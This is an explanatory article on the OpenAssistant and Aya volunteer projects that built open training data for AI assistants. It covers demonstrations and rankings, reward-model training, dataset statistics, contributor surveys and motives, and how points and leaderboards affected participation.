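# Volunteer-built training data for open AI assistants: why people contributed and why the projects ended

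## What the volunteers were asked to do

Volunteer-built training data are example conversations and judgments of their quality that unpaid people write so that anyone can train an AI assistant. An assistant such as ChatGPT begins as a language model, a program that learns to predict the next word by processing large amounts of text. Developers then train it further on examples of good answers and people's judgments about which answers are better. These examples and judgments are expensive, and companies often keep theirs private.

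In 2023 the organisers of two large volunteer projects set out to produce open training data for AI assistants. OpenAssistant, which had more contributors, opened in January, released its first dataset on 15 April and announced its closure in late October. Contributors to the other project, Aya, wrote answers in dozens of languages. Both projects left records relevant to why volunteers do this work and whether they can produce enough good data to be useful.

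### Why an assistant needs demonstrations and rankings

After pretraining, its first round of training, a language model continues whatever text it is given. If someone types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because web pages contain both patterns. Supervised fine-tuning corrects this by training the model further on demonstrations, which are example answers written to show how an assistant should reply. The model practises predicting each example answer word by word. In *OpenAssistant Conversations* (2023), Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues trained their models to predict only the assistant's side of each conversation, so the models learned to answer users and not to imitate them.

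A demonstration gives the model one acceptable answer but no information about worse ones. Rankings add that information, because a person orders several answers to the same prompt from best to worst. Developers use rankings to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people prefer. The assistant then writes answers to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training software adjusts the assistant towards higher scores. This last stage is reinforcement learning, and the whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

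The mathematics of the reward model is short. If volunteers have ranked K replies to a prompt x, each pair of replies gives one comparison, for K(K−1)/2 comparisons in all. The reward model assigns every reply y a score r(x, y). Training minimises this quantity, averaged over the pairs:

loss = −log σ( r(x, preferred reply) − r(x, other reply) )

The function σ turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1, which can be read as the predicted probability that a person prefers the first reply. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5 and a loss of about 0.69. If the preferred reply scores two points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is about 0.13. The volunteers supply only the order of the replies, not the scores.

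OpenAI had described this sequence of fine-tuning, reward model and reinforcement learning in its 2022 paper on InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. LAION's *Introduction to Open Assistant for developers* explains that OpenAssistant's organisers adopted it. In their *Vision & Roadmap* slides, the organisers estimated that they needed about 50,000 demonstrations, and noted that OpenAI had used about 13,000 samples for the same step.

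Synthetic data are training examples that a language model writes instead of a person. Distilled data are synthetic data that developers take from a stronger model to train another one. Kilcher and colleagues observed that most of the open datasets available to them were synthetic, and judged those datasets limited in complexity, creativity and quality. They intended their project to supply answers written by people.

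### Who ran OpenAssistant

Work on the project began in December 2022, shortly after OpenAI released ChatGPT, according to the technology news site The Decoder. A listing on Ecosyste.ms dates the code repository to 13 December. Four co-founders signed *We Need Your Help!* (Kilcher, Köpf and colleagues, 2023), a public appeal for contributors on 5 February: Yannic Kilcher, who runs a large YouTube channel; Andreas Köpf, who led the technical team; Huu Nguyen, of the company Ontocord; and Christoph Schuhmann, a founder of LAION. LAION is the German non-profit association behind the project, and its earlier image datasets had helped make the image generator Stable Diffusion possible, according to Hahn's *OpenAssistant*.

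OpenAssistant's *Data Collection MVP*, a slide deck of 4 January 2023, gave 15 January as the expected start of crowd-sourcing. The first published dataset covers contributions up to 12 April. The team released it with the first models on 15 April, after what one member, Stanley (2023), described in *Open Assistant Release* as four months of work. Kilcher announced the shutdown on 24 October in a video that the programmer Willison (2023) summarised on his blog in *4th November 2023*.

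As sponsors, Redmond AI provided computing power for training the models, Stability AI and Hugging Face provided computing power for running them, and Weights & Biases provided software for managing the training. LAION contributed legal input and acted as the website's official addressee. Kilcher and colleagues write that the contributors worked "absent of any financial incentives".

### The tasks

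OpenAssistant collected its data as conversation trees. Each tree began with one prompt and could branch because several people could answer the same message. Volunteers reviewed and ranked the replies. Any path from the opening prompt down to a later message reads as an ordinary conversation between a user and an assistant. LAION's *Data Schemas* specifies how to cut a tree into two kinds of training examples: demonstrations, which contain one assistant reply and the conversation leading up to it, and ranking examples, which contain the conversation so far and the competing replies in order of preference.

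On the website, volunteers could choose a type of task or let the software pick one at random, weighted towards what the project needed most. The easiest way to start contributing was to write an opening prompt. The organisers asked for realistic questions, like those people put to a search engine or a specialist, with varied phrasing and politeness. This task was so popular that the organisers introduced a lottery, and only the prompts drawn in it received replies.

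Volunteers replying as the user continued a conversation that somebody else had begun. They might ask for clarification, change the request or take the subject in another direction. The organisers cared more about variety than polish in these replies.

Replying as the assistant took the most effort. LAION's *Providing an assistant reply* instructed volunteers to "play the role of the chatbot". Replies had to be based on credible sources, stay polite even to rude users, and include a warning if the subject was medicine, law or chemistry. If the user wanted the assistant's opinion, the volunteer had to describe at least two common viewpoints without presenting any as the assistant's own. Many replies required outside research. Because the model would later imitate what the volunteers wrote, these rules also specified how the finished assistant should behave.

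One rule forbade volunteers from pasting in ChatGPT's answers, which would have passed off distilled data as human writing. LAION's *Classifying an assistant reply* told reviewers to penalise such replies, but also that the available detectors both missed machine-written text and flagged human writing. The organisers banned people they caught, deleted their contributions, and searched the database for giveaway phrases such as "as a large language model". Kilcher and colleagues conceded that these measures could not remove everything, so any single reply was probably, but not certainly, written by a person.

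In the reviewing task, called labelling, volunteers read one message in its context and decided whether it was spam, was in the wrong language, or contained personal information, hate speech or sexual content. They also rated qualities such as creativity, politeness and overall quality on five-point scales. They were supposed to skip a reply if they could not tell whether it was accurate, so a conscientious reviewer sometimes had to do nearly as much research as the writer.

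In the ranking task, the volunteer saw two or more assistant replies to the same message and dragged them into order. The January slides give the example of a user who is learning chess and wants to know the best move. One reply is a question about the state of the game, another is just the move "e4", and a third begins "It depends". Under the guidelines, volunteers were to put accuracy and helpfulness first and ignore length. They were to rank a reply that admitted ignorance below a correct reply and above a wrong one. LAION's *Ranking assistant replies* instructed them to compare every reply with the others rather than just pick the best and the worst.

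Volunteers often disagreed, so several people ranked each set and the software merged their rankings with a voting method called ranked pairs. Suppose two people rank a set A, B, C and a third ranks it B, A, C. All three put A and B above C, so the method fixes those two results first. Two of the three put A above B, so it adds that result next. The one vote for B above A contradicts this, so the method discards it. The merged order is A, B, C.

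OpenAI's annotators had ranked answers written by a model. OpenAssistant originally planned to do the same, but its volunteers ranked replies written by other volunteers. Kilcher and colleagues explain that they were already collecting these rankings for quality control and to filter out spam, so they used them for the reward model too.

### Work in single steps

Kilcher and colleagues divided the work into single units and advanced many conversation trees at once, one step at a time. They did this expressly to limit the loss of data when people left, since volunteers have no contract and many leave without notice. If somebody wrote one reply and never returned, others could still review, rank and continue it. Had the organisers paired people up to hold entire conversations, anyone whose partner disappeared would have been left with a fragment.

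Every message depended on the ones above it, which was a weakness in the design. If moderators removed a message, they also had to remove all the replies beneath it, including good ones. A bad opening prompt could waste the work of dozens of people, so the organisers had several volunteers check each prompt before anyone could answer it.

The software assigned each tree a state, and LAION's *Get Message Tree State* lists ten of them. A new prompt began in review. If it passed, it could enter a lottery, where many prompts stayed for good. If the software drew the prompt, its tree moved into the growing state, in which volunteers received requests to add replies and review other people's. Once the tree reached its target size, it moved on to ranking, or to a backlog if too many trees were already waiting for rankings. The software then merged the rankings and marked the tree as ready for export,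 or put it in a separate state if the merge failed.

Some trees also stopped growing early because volunteers had rated their messages as poor, and human moderators could halt others. Under the team's published settings, the software automatically halted a tree when more than 25 people had declined to reply to one of its messages.

### The work in one tree

The published settings allow two assistant replies to each user message and one user reply to each assistant message, with a target of nine messages per tree. If the tree fills up level by level, the opening prompt receives two assistant replies, each of those receives one user reply, and each user reply receives two more assistant replies. Every message needs three reviews, and each of the three pairs of competing assistant replies needs three rankings.

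| Level of the tree | Messages to write | Reviews | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening prompt | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Assistant replies to the prompt | 2 | 6 | 3 |
| User replies | 2 | 6 | 0 |
| Assistant replies to the user replies | 4 | 12 | 6 |
| Total | 9 | 27 | 9 |

The tree takes 45 tasks in total, or seven and a half for each of its six assistant replies. Four fifths of the tasks involve judging what other people wrote. The tree yields six demonstrations and three ranked pairs. The number of tasks is a poor guide to hours because the tasks vary greatly in size. Reviewing a user's follow-up usually meant filling in only the compulsory labels, because the software asked for the full set just one time in ten. Writing a careful assistant reply might take an evening of reading.

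These settings were in force when the team wrote its paper, but they had changed during collection. The published lottery limit of 1,000 waiting prompts per language would allow about 35,000 across 35 languages, yet the dataset contains 52,159 waiting prompts. The example is still close to the average in the dataset, where finished trees have about 8.4 messages each and messages have about 2.9 ratings each.

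### What the first dataset contained

By 12 April 2023, more than 13,500 volunteers had produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Together these total roughly 623,000, which is probably the basis for the "over 600k human-generated data points" that Kilcher advertised in *OpenAssistant RELEASED! The world's best open-source Chat AI!*. Of the messages, 8,576 were synthetic, so people wrote 152,867. The sample record of a synthetic message in the OpenAssistant dataset card includes a flag and the name of the model that wrote it, so later users can filter such messages out.

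The number of conversations is smaller than these totals suggest. The dataset has 66,497 trees, but 52,159 of them are single unanswered prompts still waiting in the lottery, which make up almost a third of all messages. Kilcher and colleagues count 10,968 trees as complete, with 92,365 messages, and recommend training on these alone for most purposes. About 17,000 other messages belong to trees that had started to grow but were unfinished or had been stopped.

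The volunteers exceeded the organisers' goal of about 50,000 demonstrations. The dataset contains 69,614 assistant messages, and people wrote at least 61,000 of them, even if every synthetic message in the dataset is an assistant message. The languages were very unevenly represented, with English and Spanish accounting for 71 percent of the messages. The team attributes the large Spanish share to publicity from well-known figures in Spanish-speaking machine learning. Slovak has 19 messages, too few to teach a model much about answering in Slovak.

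The organisers paid no wages, so they had to rely on other reasons for people to come back. They hoped to draw on both intrinsic motivation, which comes from a task's interest, meaning or company, and extrinsic motivation, which comes from a separate reward such as money, prizes or rank. Their roadmap includes gamification among the main efforts. Gamification is the use of points, levels, badges or leaderboards in a task that is not a game, and OpenAssistant had points, levels and leaderboards. Such rewards may also reduce intrinsic motivation, an effect called crowding out. For example, a person who used to enjoy explaining algebra may start answering for the points, then lose interest in answering once the points no longer appeal to them.

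### Aya

The second main case is Aya, which Cohere For AI, the research arm of the AI company Cohere, organised to reduce the dominance of English in this kind of data. *Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) reports 2,997 registered users in 119 countries and a dataset of 204,114 prompt-answer pairs in 65 languages, built by the volunteers during 2023. The work was simpler in form than OpenAssistant's. Contributors wrote both a prompt and its answer, edited existing pairs, or rated what others had submitted. They wrote 138,844 pairs from scratch, and the other 65,270 are edited versions of existing material, much of it by fellow contributors. Aya's volunteers did not build branching conversations or rank competing answers, so their dataset contains demonstrations but no rankings for a reward model.

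## What contributors said about their reasons

The volunteers' own statements are the most direct evidence of why they took part. OpenAssistant's team sent its contributors a questionnaire, and Aya's organisers described what they saw while running their project. Both accounts are favourable and cover committed volunteers better than people who did a few tasks and left.

### OpenAssistant's survey

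Kilcher and colleagues announced their questionnaire on the project's channel on Discord, a group chat service. It covered demographics, motivation and satisfaction. They collected 270 responses, equal to about 2 percent of the more than 13,500 contributors to the dataset.

In the satisfaction part, respondents rated six statements on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The table combines the two levels of agreement and the two levels of disagreement, and its percentages are rounded.

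| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Neutral | Disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| It was clear what to do and how to contribute | 81 | 11 | 8 |
| I could always ask the community and moderators for help | 59 | 32 | 10 |
| The tasks were enjoyable and engaging | 62 | 28 | 10 |
| The tasks were repetitive | 41 | 37 | 21 |
| The messages I rated or ranked were of really high quality | 59 | 30 | 11 |
| Overall, I am glad I contributed | 96 | 3 | 1 |

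Almost all respondents (258) were glad to have contributed, but only 168 found the tasks enjoyable. At least 90 respondents, a third of the total, were glad they had contributed without agreeing that the tasks were enjoyable. The gap is wider for strong agreement: 81 percent strongly agreed that they were glad, and only 20 percent strongly agreed that they had enjoyed the tasks. Many respondents presumably valued something besides the tasks, such as the project's purpose or the company of other contributors.

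About twice as many respondents agreed that the tasks were repetitive as disagreed. This fits the project's design, in which most tasks involved judging other people's messages. Given the totals, at least ten respondents must have said both that the tasks were repetitive and that they enjoyed them.

The team also asked about earlier volunteering. OpenAssistant was the first community project for 111 of the 270. Another 110 had contributed to a few projects, 44 to multiple open-source projects, and five preferred not to say.

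The OpenAssistant respondents were overwhelmingly male. In an earlier version of the paper, based on the first 226 answers, Kilcher and colleagues counted 201 men and 10 women. They gave a median age of 26 and warned that the dataset was bound to reflect that group's values and interests. Aya's contributors were more mixed. Singh and colleagues report that 68.1 percent of registered users identified as male and 28.5 percent as female. These figures come from the registration form, so they include people who signed up and did little, whereas OpenAssistant's cover only those who answered the questionnaire.

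Kilcher and colleagues broke down respondents' stated motives by level of education and described the motives as strongly diverse. They reported similar diversity in how well respondents knew AI and in how they planned to use the finished assistant.

### Four reasons to write for an open assistant

Volunteers could write the same answer for OpenAssistant for different reasons. They might want a free alternative to ChatGPT, believe that training data should be public, hope to learn something, or like answering questions. Different events would weaken these motives, so they are worth separating.

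The organisers appealed openly to the wish for a free assistant. In their February appeal, Kilcher and colleagues presented the project as "the largest and most open alternative to ChatGPT". Wanting the product is a familiar motive in open-source software, whose code is published for anyone to use and change. Newcomers often fix a program because they need the fix themselves.

Wanting a free assistant is a weak reason to keep writing training data. A programmer who repairs a fault can use the repaired program the same day, but a volunteer who wrote one of OpenAssistant's roughly 70,000 assistant messages barely changed the resulting model, and could have downloaded it without writing anything. The motive would also weaken as soon as somebody else released a free assistant that was good enough.

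Open-source ideals depend less on the product, because people who hold them want data and models to be public even if they never use them. Kilcher and colleagues made this case in their paper, objecting that a few laboratories monopolised access to good data. A volunteer with this motive would not be satisfied by a free chatbot whose owner kept the training data secret, but might feel less needed once other groups had published open datasets. The 154 respondents with earlier community projects may have held such ideals, but their experience alone does not prove it, because people also join community projects for friends, practice or their CVs.

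At least one contributor joined OpenAssistant to learn. In *Topic 3*, a student describes joining in connection with a class on open-source projects. The student found the project's code page, discovered that it belonged to LAION, and observed the community before taking part. This kind of motivation can be strong for a few weeks and then fade when the course ends or the contributor has learned what they wanted to.

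Volunteers' enjoyment depended on the task. Kilcher and colleagues write that many users most enjoyed replying as the assistant, despite the effort, because the topics were so varied. The project offered random tasks partly to add variety. A Reddit user, coconautico, pitched the work as fun, urging readers to "play this Q&A game". Volunteers who come for the variety may leave if interesting questions run short and reviewing takes up most of their time.

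One person can hold all four motives, and organisers can appeal to several at once. The same Reddit post also said that the project already had more data than OpenAI had at ChatGPT's launch, which appeals to people who want a serious rival. It then called for speakers of languages other than English and Spanish, so that the assistant would have expert knowledge from all over the world. Aya's organisers made language their project's main purpose.

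### Language and company in Aya

Singh and colleagues explain that "aya" means "fern" in Twi, a language of Ghana. They chose the name to stand for endurance, resourcefulness and defiance, like a fern growing in barren conditions. Many languages have little digital text, and some are disappearing. If volunteers don't write examples in these languages, perhaps nobody will, which gives their speakers a reason to contribute that English speakers lack.

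Singh and colleagues' account of the contributors emphasizes community and identity. Volunteers shared playlists of favourite songs from their home countries, recipes from their childhoods and photographs of the views from their home offices. They debated how the dataset should represent their languages, and some challenged the coordinators' assumptions about what counted as a language rather than a regional dialect. More than one contributor wrote examples with their grandparents. Singh and colleagues considered the social interactions between contributors, machine learning researchers and social scientists crucial to the project's success.

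This is the organisers' description, not a survey. They do not say how many volunteers shared recipes or worked with relatives, and striking stories are more likely to be published than ordinary ones. Many of the writers belonged to Cohere For AI's research community, so they were well placed to know the participants but had an interest in presenting the project as a success.

The contribution counts give the account some support. Malagasy, the main language of Madagascar, received 14,597 contributions, the most of any language in the dataset and more than three times as many as English. Its contributions were also among the most evenly spread across people, so the total did not come from just one or two enthusiasts. Wolof, a West African language, was not among the 101 languages the organisers had planned to support, but its speakers contributed so much that it entered the final dataset.

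Pride in a neglected language would explain both cases, but so would a good local organiser, an existing network of friends or more free time. Kurdish speakers could also complain that current technology serves them badly, yet Kurdish has only 79 contributions, the fewest in the dataset. The comparison with English is even weaker evidence of motivation because the organisers had asked volunteers to concentrate on other languages.

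Singh and colleagues suggested that some groups may have lasted longer than others because volunteers differed in how much other activity they had to give up, in their cultural beliefs about sharing data, and in how badly they thought existing technology served their language. They did not claim to know the reason, and they recommended further research into why certain networks stayed motivated throughout.

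Some people stopped for reasons unrelated to motivation, so a drop in output did not always mean they had lost interest. The Burmese team began with 35 motivated volunteers, who withdrew as civil war broke out in Myanmar. The volunteer ambassador for Armenian also had to leave because of a conflict. Power cuts and unstable internet connections ended some video meetings early.

Aya's organisers also posted gifts to committed volunteers as thanks, but could not deliver them to Somalia, Yemen or Palestine. Shipping to Palestine would have cost an estimated 294 US dollars per T-shirt. Nothing in the account suggests that people contributed to get the shirts.

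### Motives in older volunteer projects

Researchers had been asking unpaid contributors about their motives long before either project began. Oded Nov surveyed 151 editors of the English Wikipedia for *What Motivates Wikipedians?* (2007). The editors rated fun as their strongest motive, followed by ideology, chiefly the belief that information should be free. They rated career benefits and the wishes of friends near the bottom.

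Nov also found that editors who rated fun more highly spent more time on Wikipedia, while those who rated ideology more highly did not spend significantly more. Volunteers can therefore widely and sincerely share a belief that does not predict how much work each of them does. If the same is true of AI training data, open-source ideals would help to recruit volunteers, but organisers would need enjoyable tasks to get much work from them.

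Citizen science volunteers, members of the public who help with research, put more weight on purpose. In Galaxy Zoo, they classified photographs of galaxies by shape. Jordan Raddick and colleagues surveyed nearly 11,000 of them for *Galaxy Zoo: Motivations of Citizen Scientists* (2013), and the most common main reason was a desire to contribute to scientific research. Galaxy Zoo resembles OpenAssistant's reviewing tasks in that both involve many small judgments that become useful only when combined. The respondents who were glad to have helped OpenAssistant but didn't enjoy the tasks may have had a similar motive.

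Open-source programmers give a longer list of reasons, including enjoyment, learning, reputation, belonging to a community, needing the software and being paid. Newcomers more often mention learning, fun and their careers, while experienced contributors more often mention altruism, ideology and pay. Contributors who do other work, such as translation or documentation, are much less likely than programmers to cite fun and more likely to cite ideology. Most of OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote and judged text, so they may be more like these contributors than like programmers.

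Contributors in all three settings cited enjoyment and belief in a purpose, and learning was also a prominent reason in open source. These findings don't establish what keeps people contributing, because the surveys measured how many hours people worked at the time rather than how long they continued. Someone who edits Wikipedia for ten hours a week may stop sooner than someone who edits for one.

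Companionship may matter more for whether people stay. In the Mozilla forum post *But what motivates participants?*, plwt summarized two findings from a news report about research on open-source developers. Developers whose work had a social element were more likely to continue contributing, and those with both internal and external motivations contributed more. The first finding fits Aya's stories of shared songs and recipes, but plwt had not read the research itself. The causation could also run the other way, since people who stay longer have more time to make friends.

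### What the answers leave out

People who had left were the least likely to see OpenAssistant's questionnaire. Kilcher and colleagues acknowledged that announcing it on Discord favoured people who used the channel and were active around that time, and they intended to email registered users as well. They also noted that poor English could discourage people from answering, and planned translations into languages such as Spanish, whose speakers wrote more than a quarter of the messages in the dataset.

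Including the volunteers who had left could change the survey's result a great deal. If 62 percent of 1,500 active volunteers enjoyed the tasks, as in the survey, but only 30 percent of the 12,000 who had left did, the share for all volunteers would be about 34 percent. The 30 percent is invented, but the survey provides no better figure for those who left.

Collecting more answers in the same way would not solve the problem, because a sample can stay biased however large it grows. The proportion who enjoyed the tasks was 62 percent among both the first 226 respondents and all 270, which suggests only that chance had little effect on the result. GitHub (2017), which hosts open-source code, used a stronger method for its own survey. It gathered 5,500 responses from randomly sampled people across more than 3,800 projects, and kept them separate from over 500 responses obtained without random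 sampling. OpenAssistant could have randomly sampled its registered users, although those who had lost interest might still have ignored the email.

The survey also gave every respondent equal weight, although Kilcher and colleagues found that a small number of very active users had written a significant share of the dataset. If those users had unusual motives, the average answer would explain little about why much of the data was written. A project that depends on a few hundred prolific writers needs to know what motivates them, even if thousands of occasional contributors have other reasons.

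Stated motives can also differ from actual ones. Volunteers may be more willing to say that they believe in open science than that they enjoy seeing their names on a leaderboard, and they may not know how much each reason affects them. Open-source developers give only moderately consistent answers to related questions about their motivation, and some of their answers contain mistakes or self-promotion. A choice experiment, in which contributors choose between projects with different features, can reveal preferences that they would not state directly.

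Motives also don't fully explain when people joined. Kilcher and colleagues compared the community's growth with when YouTube videos about the project appeared, and concluded that certain media events had influenced the influx of new contributors. Someone who already believed in open-source AI might have joined in February because a favourite channel mentioned OpenAssistant that week, but if asked why they joined, they would probably mention the belief and not the video.

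A single questionnaire also cannot show whether enthusiasm was fading. The team would have had to question the same people again some months later, including those who had stopped contributing. The platforms' activity logs record what volunteers did and when, so they are a better source for how long people stayed.

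## What the platforms' records show about points, leaderboards and staying power

OpenAssistant and Aya both counted each volunteer's contributions and displayed the counts as points and leaderboards. These records are good evidence of how unevenly volunteers shared the work and, for Aya, how soon many of them stopped. They are much weaker evidence that points made people work harder or better, because neither team compared volunteers who had points with those who didn't.

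### How OpenAssistant awarded points

OpenAssistant's volunteers earned points for completing tasks, with more for harder ones. For example, Kilcher and colleagues gave more points for replying as the assistant than for writing an opening prompt, to encourage people to do the more laborious task.

Volunteers earned some points as soon as they submitted an answer, but much of the reward came later and depended on other people. The writer earned more if other volunteers reviewed the answer and agreed that it wasn't spam, and more again if the conversation tree reached the ranking stage and people ranked the answer above its competitors. The writer could lose points if reviewers labeled the answer as spam or voted it down.

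The delay made spam less rewarding, since someone who submitted fifty careless answers would collect only the first instalment of points and might lose that too. It also made the reward depend on how active a language's volunteers were. In a language with only a handful of volunteers, someone who wrote a careful answer could wait indefinitely for it to be ranked and to receive the remaining points.

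The website ranked volunteers by their points for the day, the week, the month and the whole project, so someone who joined in March could top the daily board without catching up on two months of other people's work. Points also raised a volunteer's level, a mark of experience. Kilcher and colleagues suggested that a high level might one day give volunteers priority access to the more engaging tasks.

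LAION's *Get Leaderboard*, a page of documentation for programmers, lists what the software could report about each person, including how many of their replies reviewers had accepted, how often those replies had ranked first, second or third, when the person was last active, and their streak in days. Language-learning apps use streaks to make people reluctant to miss a day. On LAION's discussion board, people proposed other features, such as teams and digital badges called GitPOAPs.

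Moderators had a separate leaderboard, the Trollboard, which ranked volunteers by the negative labels, reports and down-votes they had received. There were far more volunteers than moderators, so the Trollboard helped moderators check the most likely offenders first. They could delete a single message or everything a person had written. Kilcher and colleagues considered it an effective tool.

One complaint was not enough to remove an answer. Under the published settings, the software automatically deleted a reply only if it received more than four red flags. A German reply about a control panel for live video streams, for example, passed review and stayed in the Hugging Face dataset with one down-vote and one red flag. In a sample of 74,781 messages in five languages, Kilcher and colleagues found that only 3,422, or 4.6 percent, had failed review or been removed by a moderator. Some of those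 were acceptable messages that sat beneath a bad one.

Kilcher and colleagues describe points and leaderboards as one of their two main methods of quality control, alongside manual review by moderators, but they do not measure how much the points contributed. The site also had a progress bar under the text box that encouraged people to write longer replies, although under the guidelines, volunteers were supposed to ignore length when ranking those replies.

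### How Aya awarded points

Under Aya's first rules, a new prompt and answer earned two points, according to Singh and colleagues. Working on an existing pair earned up to three: one each for rating it, editing the prompt and editing the answer. An editor could therefore earn more than a writer, and correcting a comma would earn as much as rewriting a paragraph. The team kept the most trivial edits out of the dataset by requiring changes of at least five characters across the prompt and answer combined.

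Aya had daily, weekly and overall leaderboards. Volunteers could filter them by language, so a Yoruba speaker could compete with other Yoruba speakers instead of with the most prolific people on the site. Each day, a bot on the project's Discord server posted the top ten contributors, the totals for each region and the number of days left. The organisers also ran short challenges and sprints with shared goals.

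Volunteers who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and Aya clothing. Few people could have qualified, since the 204,114 pairs in the dataset would be enough for only 408 of the 2,997 registered users to contribute 500 each. Databricks, a software company, instead held a prize contest to get its own employees to write examples.

Halfway through the project, Singh and colleagues introduced the Aya Score, which took quality into account:

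Aya Score = (Q − 3) × E + A × C

E is the number of pairs a volunteer has edited, and C is the number they have written from scratch. Q is the average rating other volunteers gave the edits, where 1 means much worse than the original, 3 means no noticeable difference and 5 means much better. If Q is below 3, the edits don't count. A is the share of the volunteer's reviewed new pairs that received a thumbs-up.

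The score could reverse the order of the leaderboard. The table compares two invented volunteers whose edits always changed both the prompt and the answer. Their 80 percent approval rate is close to the real average of about 81 percent for new Aya pairs.

| | Volunteer 1 | Volunteer 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Edited pairs | 100 | 300 |
| Average rating of the edits | 4.2 | 3.1 |
| New pairs | 50 | 50 |
| Approval of the new pairs | 80% | 80% |
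| Points under the first rules | 400 | 1,000 |
| Aya Score | 160 | 70 |

Poor edits can also lower a volunteer's score under this formula. If every edit receives the same number of ratings, each edit adds its rating minus 3 to (Q − 3) × E. An edit rated 5 adds two points, an edit rated 3 adds nothing, and an edit rated 2 subtracts one, although the total for edits can't fall below zero.

Peer ratings have weaknesses of their own. Reviewers could see who had made an edit, and they competed with that person on the same leaderboard, so they could favour friends or mark down rivals. The system also needed enough people in each language to rate one another's work, and Sindhi had only one active contributor.

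### What followed the Aya Score

After the Aya Score appeared, volunteers submitted more new pairs and more edits, and their answers became markedly longer. Singh and colleagues attribute this to the score, but their evidence is a chart of contributions and answer lengths before and after the change, which cannot separate the score's effect from other influences at the time.

The organisers held sprints, recruited in new countries and counted down to a deadline. They also added a second way to sign in, which brought a jump in registrations. Any of these could have increased contributions during the second half of the project. Volunteers also came and went throughout, so many of those writing after the change had not written before it.

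Turnover among contributors could have lengthened the average answer even if nobody changed how they wrote, because answer lengths varied widely between languages. Japanese answers were on average 31 percent shorter than their prompts, while Yoruba answers were about 26 times as long as theirs. The average would rise if speakers of languages with long answers contributed a larger share of the work in the second half.

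In one of their guidelines, the organisers had also urged volunteers to expand short answers into full sentences or paragraphs. The increase in length therefore suggests that volunteers followed an instruction, which they might have done without a score. In a Portuguese example from the dataset, the answer to a question about the capital of the Brazilian state of Bahia gives the city's name, Salvador, and the year of its founding, then describes its colonial architecture.

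Longer answers were only slightly more popular with reviewers. Singh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between the combined length of a prompt and answer and the approval it received, so length accounts for about 7 percent of the variation in approval in a linear fit. The link may be partly circular, because reviewers worked under the same guidelines and had reason to approve of fuller answers. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that length does not necessarily imply quality, but they consider long answers useful for teaching a model to write natural text.

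The comparison would have been more informative if the organisers had introduced the score in randomly chosen languages first, then compared approval rates there with those in the other languages. The chart does provide some evidence that stricter scoring did not cause a visible fall in the number of contributions.

### How much each person did

OpenAssistant's 13,500 volunteers completed more than 625,000 tasks. That is about 46 each, almost the same as the 45 needed for one nine-message conversation tree. The average volunteer wrote about eleven messages: roughly five opening prompts, two follow-ups as the user, and four or five replies as the assistant.

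Few volunteers can have been close to this average, because a small number of heavy users did a significant share of the work. If, for illustration, 500 people had completed half of the tasks, they would have done 625 each and the other 13,000 would have done 24 each. Losing 100 of the heavy users would then have reduced output as much as losing 2,600 of the others.

Aya's average of 68 pairs per registered user is similarly misleading, because many of those users have no work in the dataset. The 65 languages had an average of 24.75 contributors each, or about 1,600 in total, with anyone who wrote in two languages counted twice. At least about 1,400 of the 2,997 registered users are therefore missing from the dataset. Some of them may only have rated other people's work, or written in a language that the organisers left out because it had fewer than 50 contributions.

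The contributors who do appear in the dataset averaged at least 127 pairs each, but again the number varied widely. Singh and colleagues describe a long tail of people who made only one or two contributions. Half of the languages had 15 contributors or fewer. In 12 languages, five people or fewer produced all of the data. In Zulu and Sindhi, a single person wrote and edited everything, so a model trained on the Zulu examples learns how one volunteer answers questions in that language.

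When a few people contribute much of a dataset, one person's misunderstanding can affect a noticeable part of it. Singh and colleagues found a contributor with 3,684 contributions in English, Somali and Standard Arabic who had misunderstood what a prompt was. This person used the start of a passage as the prompt and the rest as the answer, without an instruction to continue the text. If all of these pairs reached the published dataset, they make up 1.8 percent of it. Under Aya's first scoring rules, this person would have ranked very high.

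### More prompts than volunteers could answer

OpenAssistant's volunteers wrote far more prompts than they answered. In the dataset, 52,159 conversation trees, or 78 percent, never got past the opening prompt. One volunteer had to write each of these prompts, and others had to review it. If the unanswered prompts received as many reviews as the average message, they accounted for about 200,000 tasks, nearly a third of the total.

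A full tree takes 45 tasks, and four of them are done by the time its prompt passes review, leaving 41. Completing the trees for 52,159 such prompts would have taken about 2.1 million more tasks, more than three times as many as the volunteers completed in total.

To restore the balance, the organisers awarded fewer points for prompts and weighted the random choice of tasks towards whatever the project needed. Under the published settings, the software also stopped asking for new prompts when 100 trees were already active or 100 prompts were under review. A surplus of prompts built up anyway. It might have been larger without the lower points, but the points did not steer enough people towards the harder work. The organisers were partly responsible for the surplus, since they could have stopped accepting prompts sooner.

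Prompts were popular even though many users reportedly most enjoyed replying as the assistant, perhaps because different people did the two tasks. A curious visitor can type a question in a minute and never return, whereas someone who enjoys researching answers is likely to be a regular. Thousands of visitors who left a few prompts each would produce a surplus of prompts, even if the regulars spent most of their time on replies.

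Kilcher and colleagues used unanswered prompts for reinforcement learning, where the model writes the replies itself. A surplus of prompts therefore does less harm at that stage than in supervised fine-tuning.

### How long Aya's volunteers stayed

Aya's contributors were active on five days on average. Most did a lot soon after joining and then less and less, while a smaller group kept up a steady pace for long periods. Only a small fraction took part throughout the year-long project. The steady group raises the average, so the typical volunteer was probably active on fewer than five days.

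When contributors stay so briefly, a project has to recruit constantly. The number of people active on an average day equals the number who join each day multiplied by the number of days each is active. Aya collected data for about eight months, or 240 days. Even if all 2,997 registered users had been active for five days, the site would have had about 62 contributors on an average day, which is less than one for each of its 65 languages.

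The organisers were partly responsible for the burst of activity after people joined. They held a weekly meeting for new contributors, where they explained the project and ended by challenging people to submit a few examples on the spot. Someone who attended, contributed for an hour and never came back would look in the records like an enthusiastic starter who lost interest, but may simply have enjoyed the meeting.

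Aya's steady contributors also had reasons other than the leaderboard to return. Over the project's lifetime, 84 volunteer language ambassadors recruited speakers and dealt with problems in their languages. Many of them led weekly or fortnightly sessions in which people wrote examples together. Singh and colleagues introduced the leaderboards, gifts, meetings and ambassadors as parts of one programme, so their records do not show the separate effects of competition and social contact.

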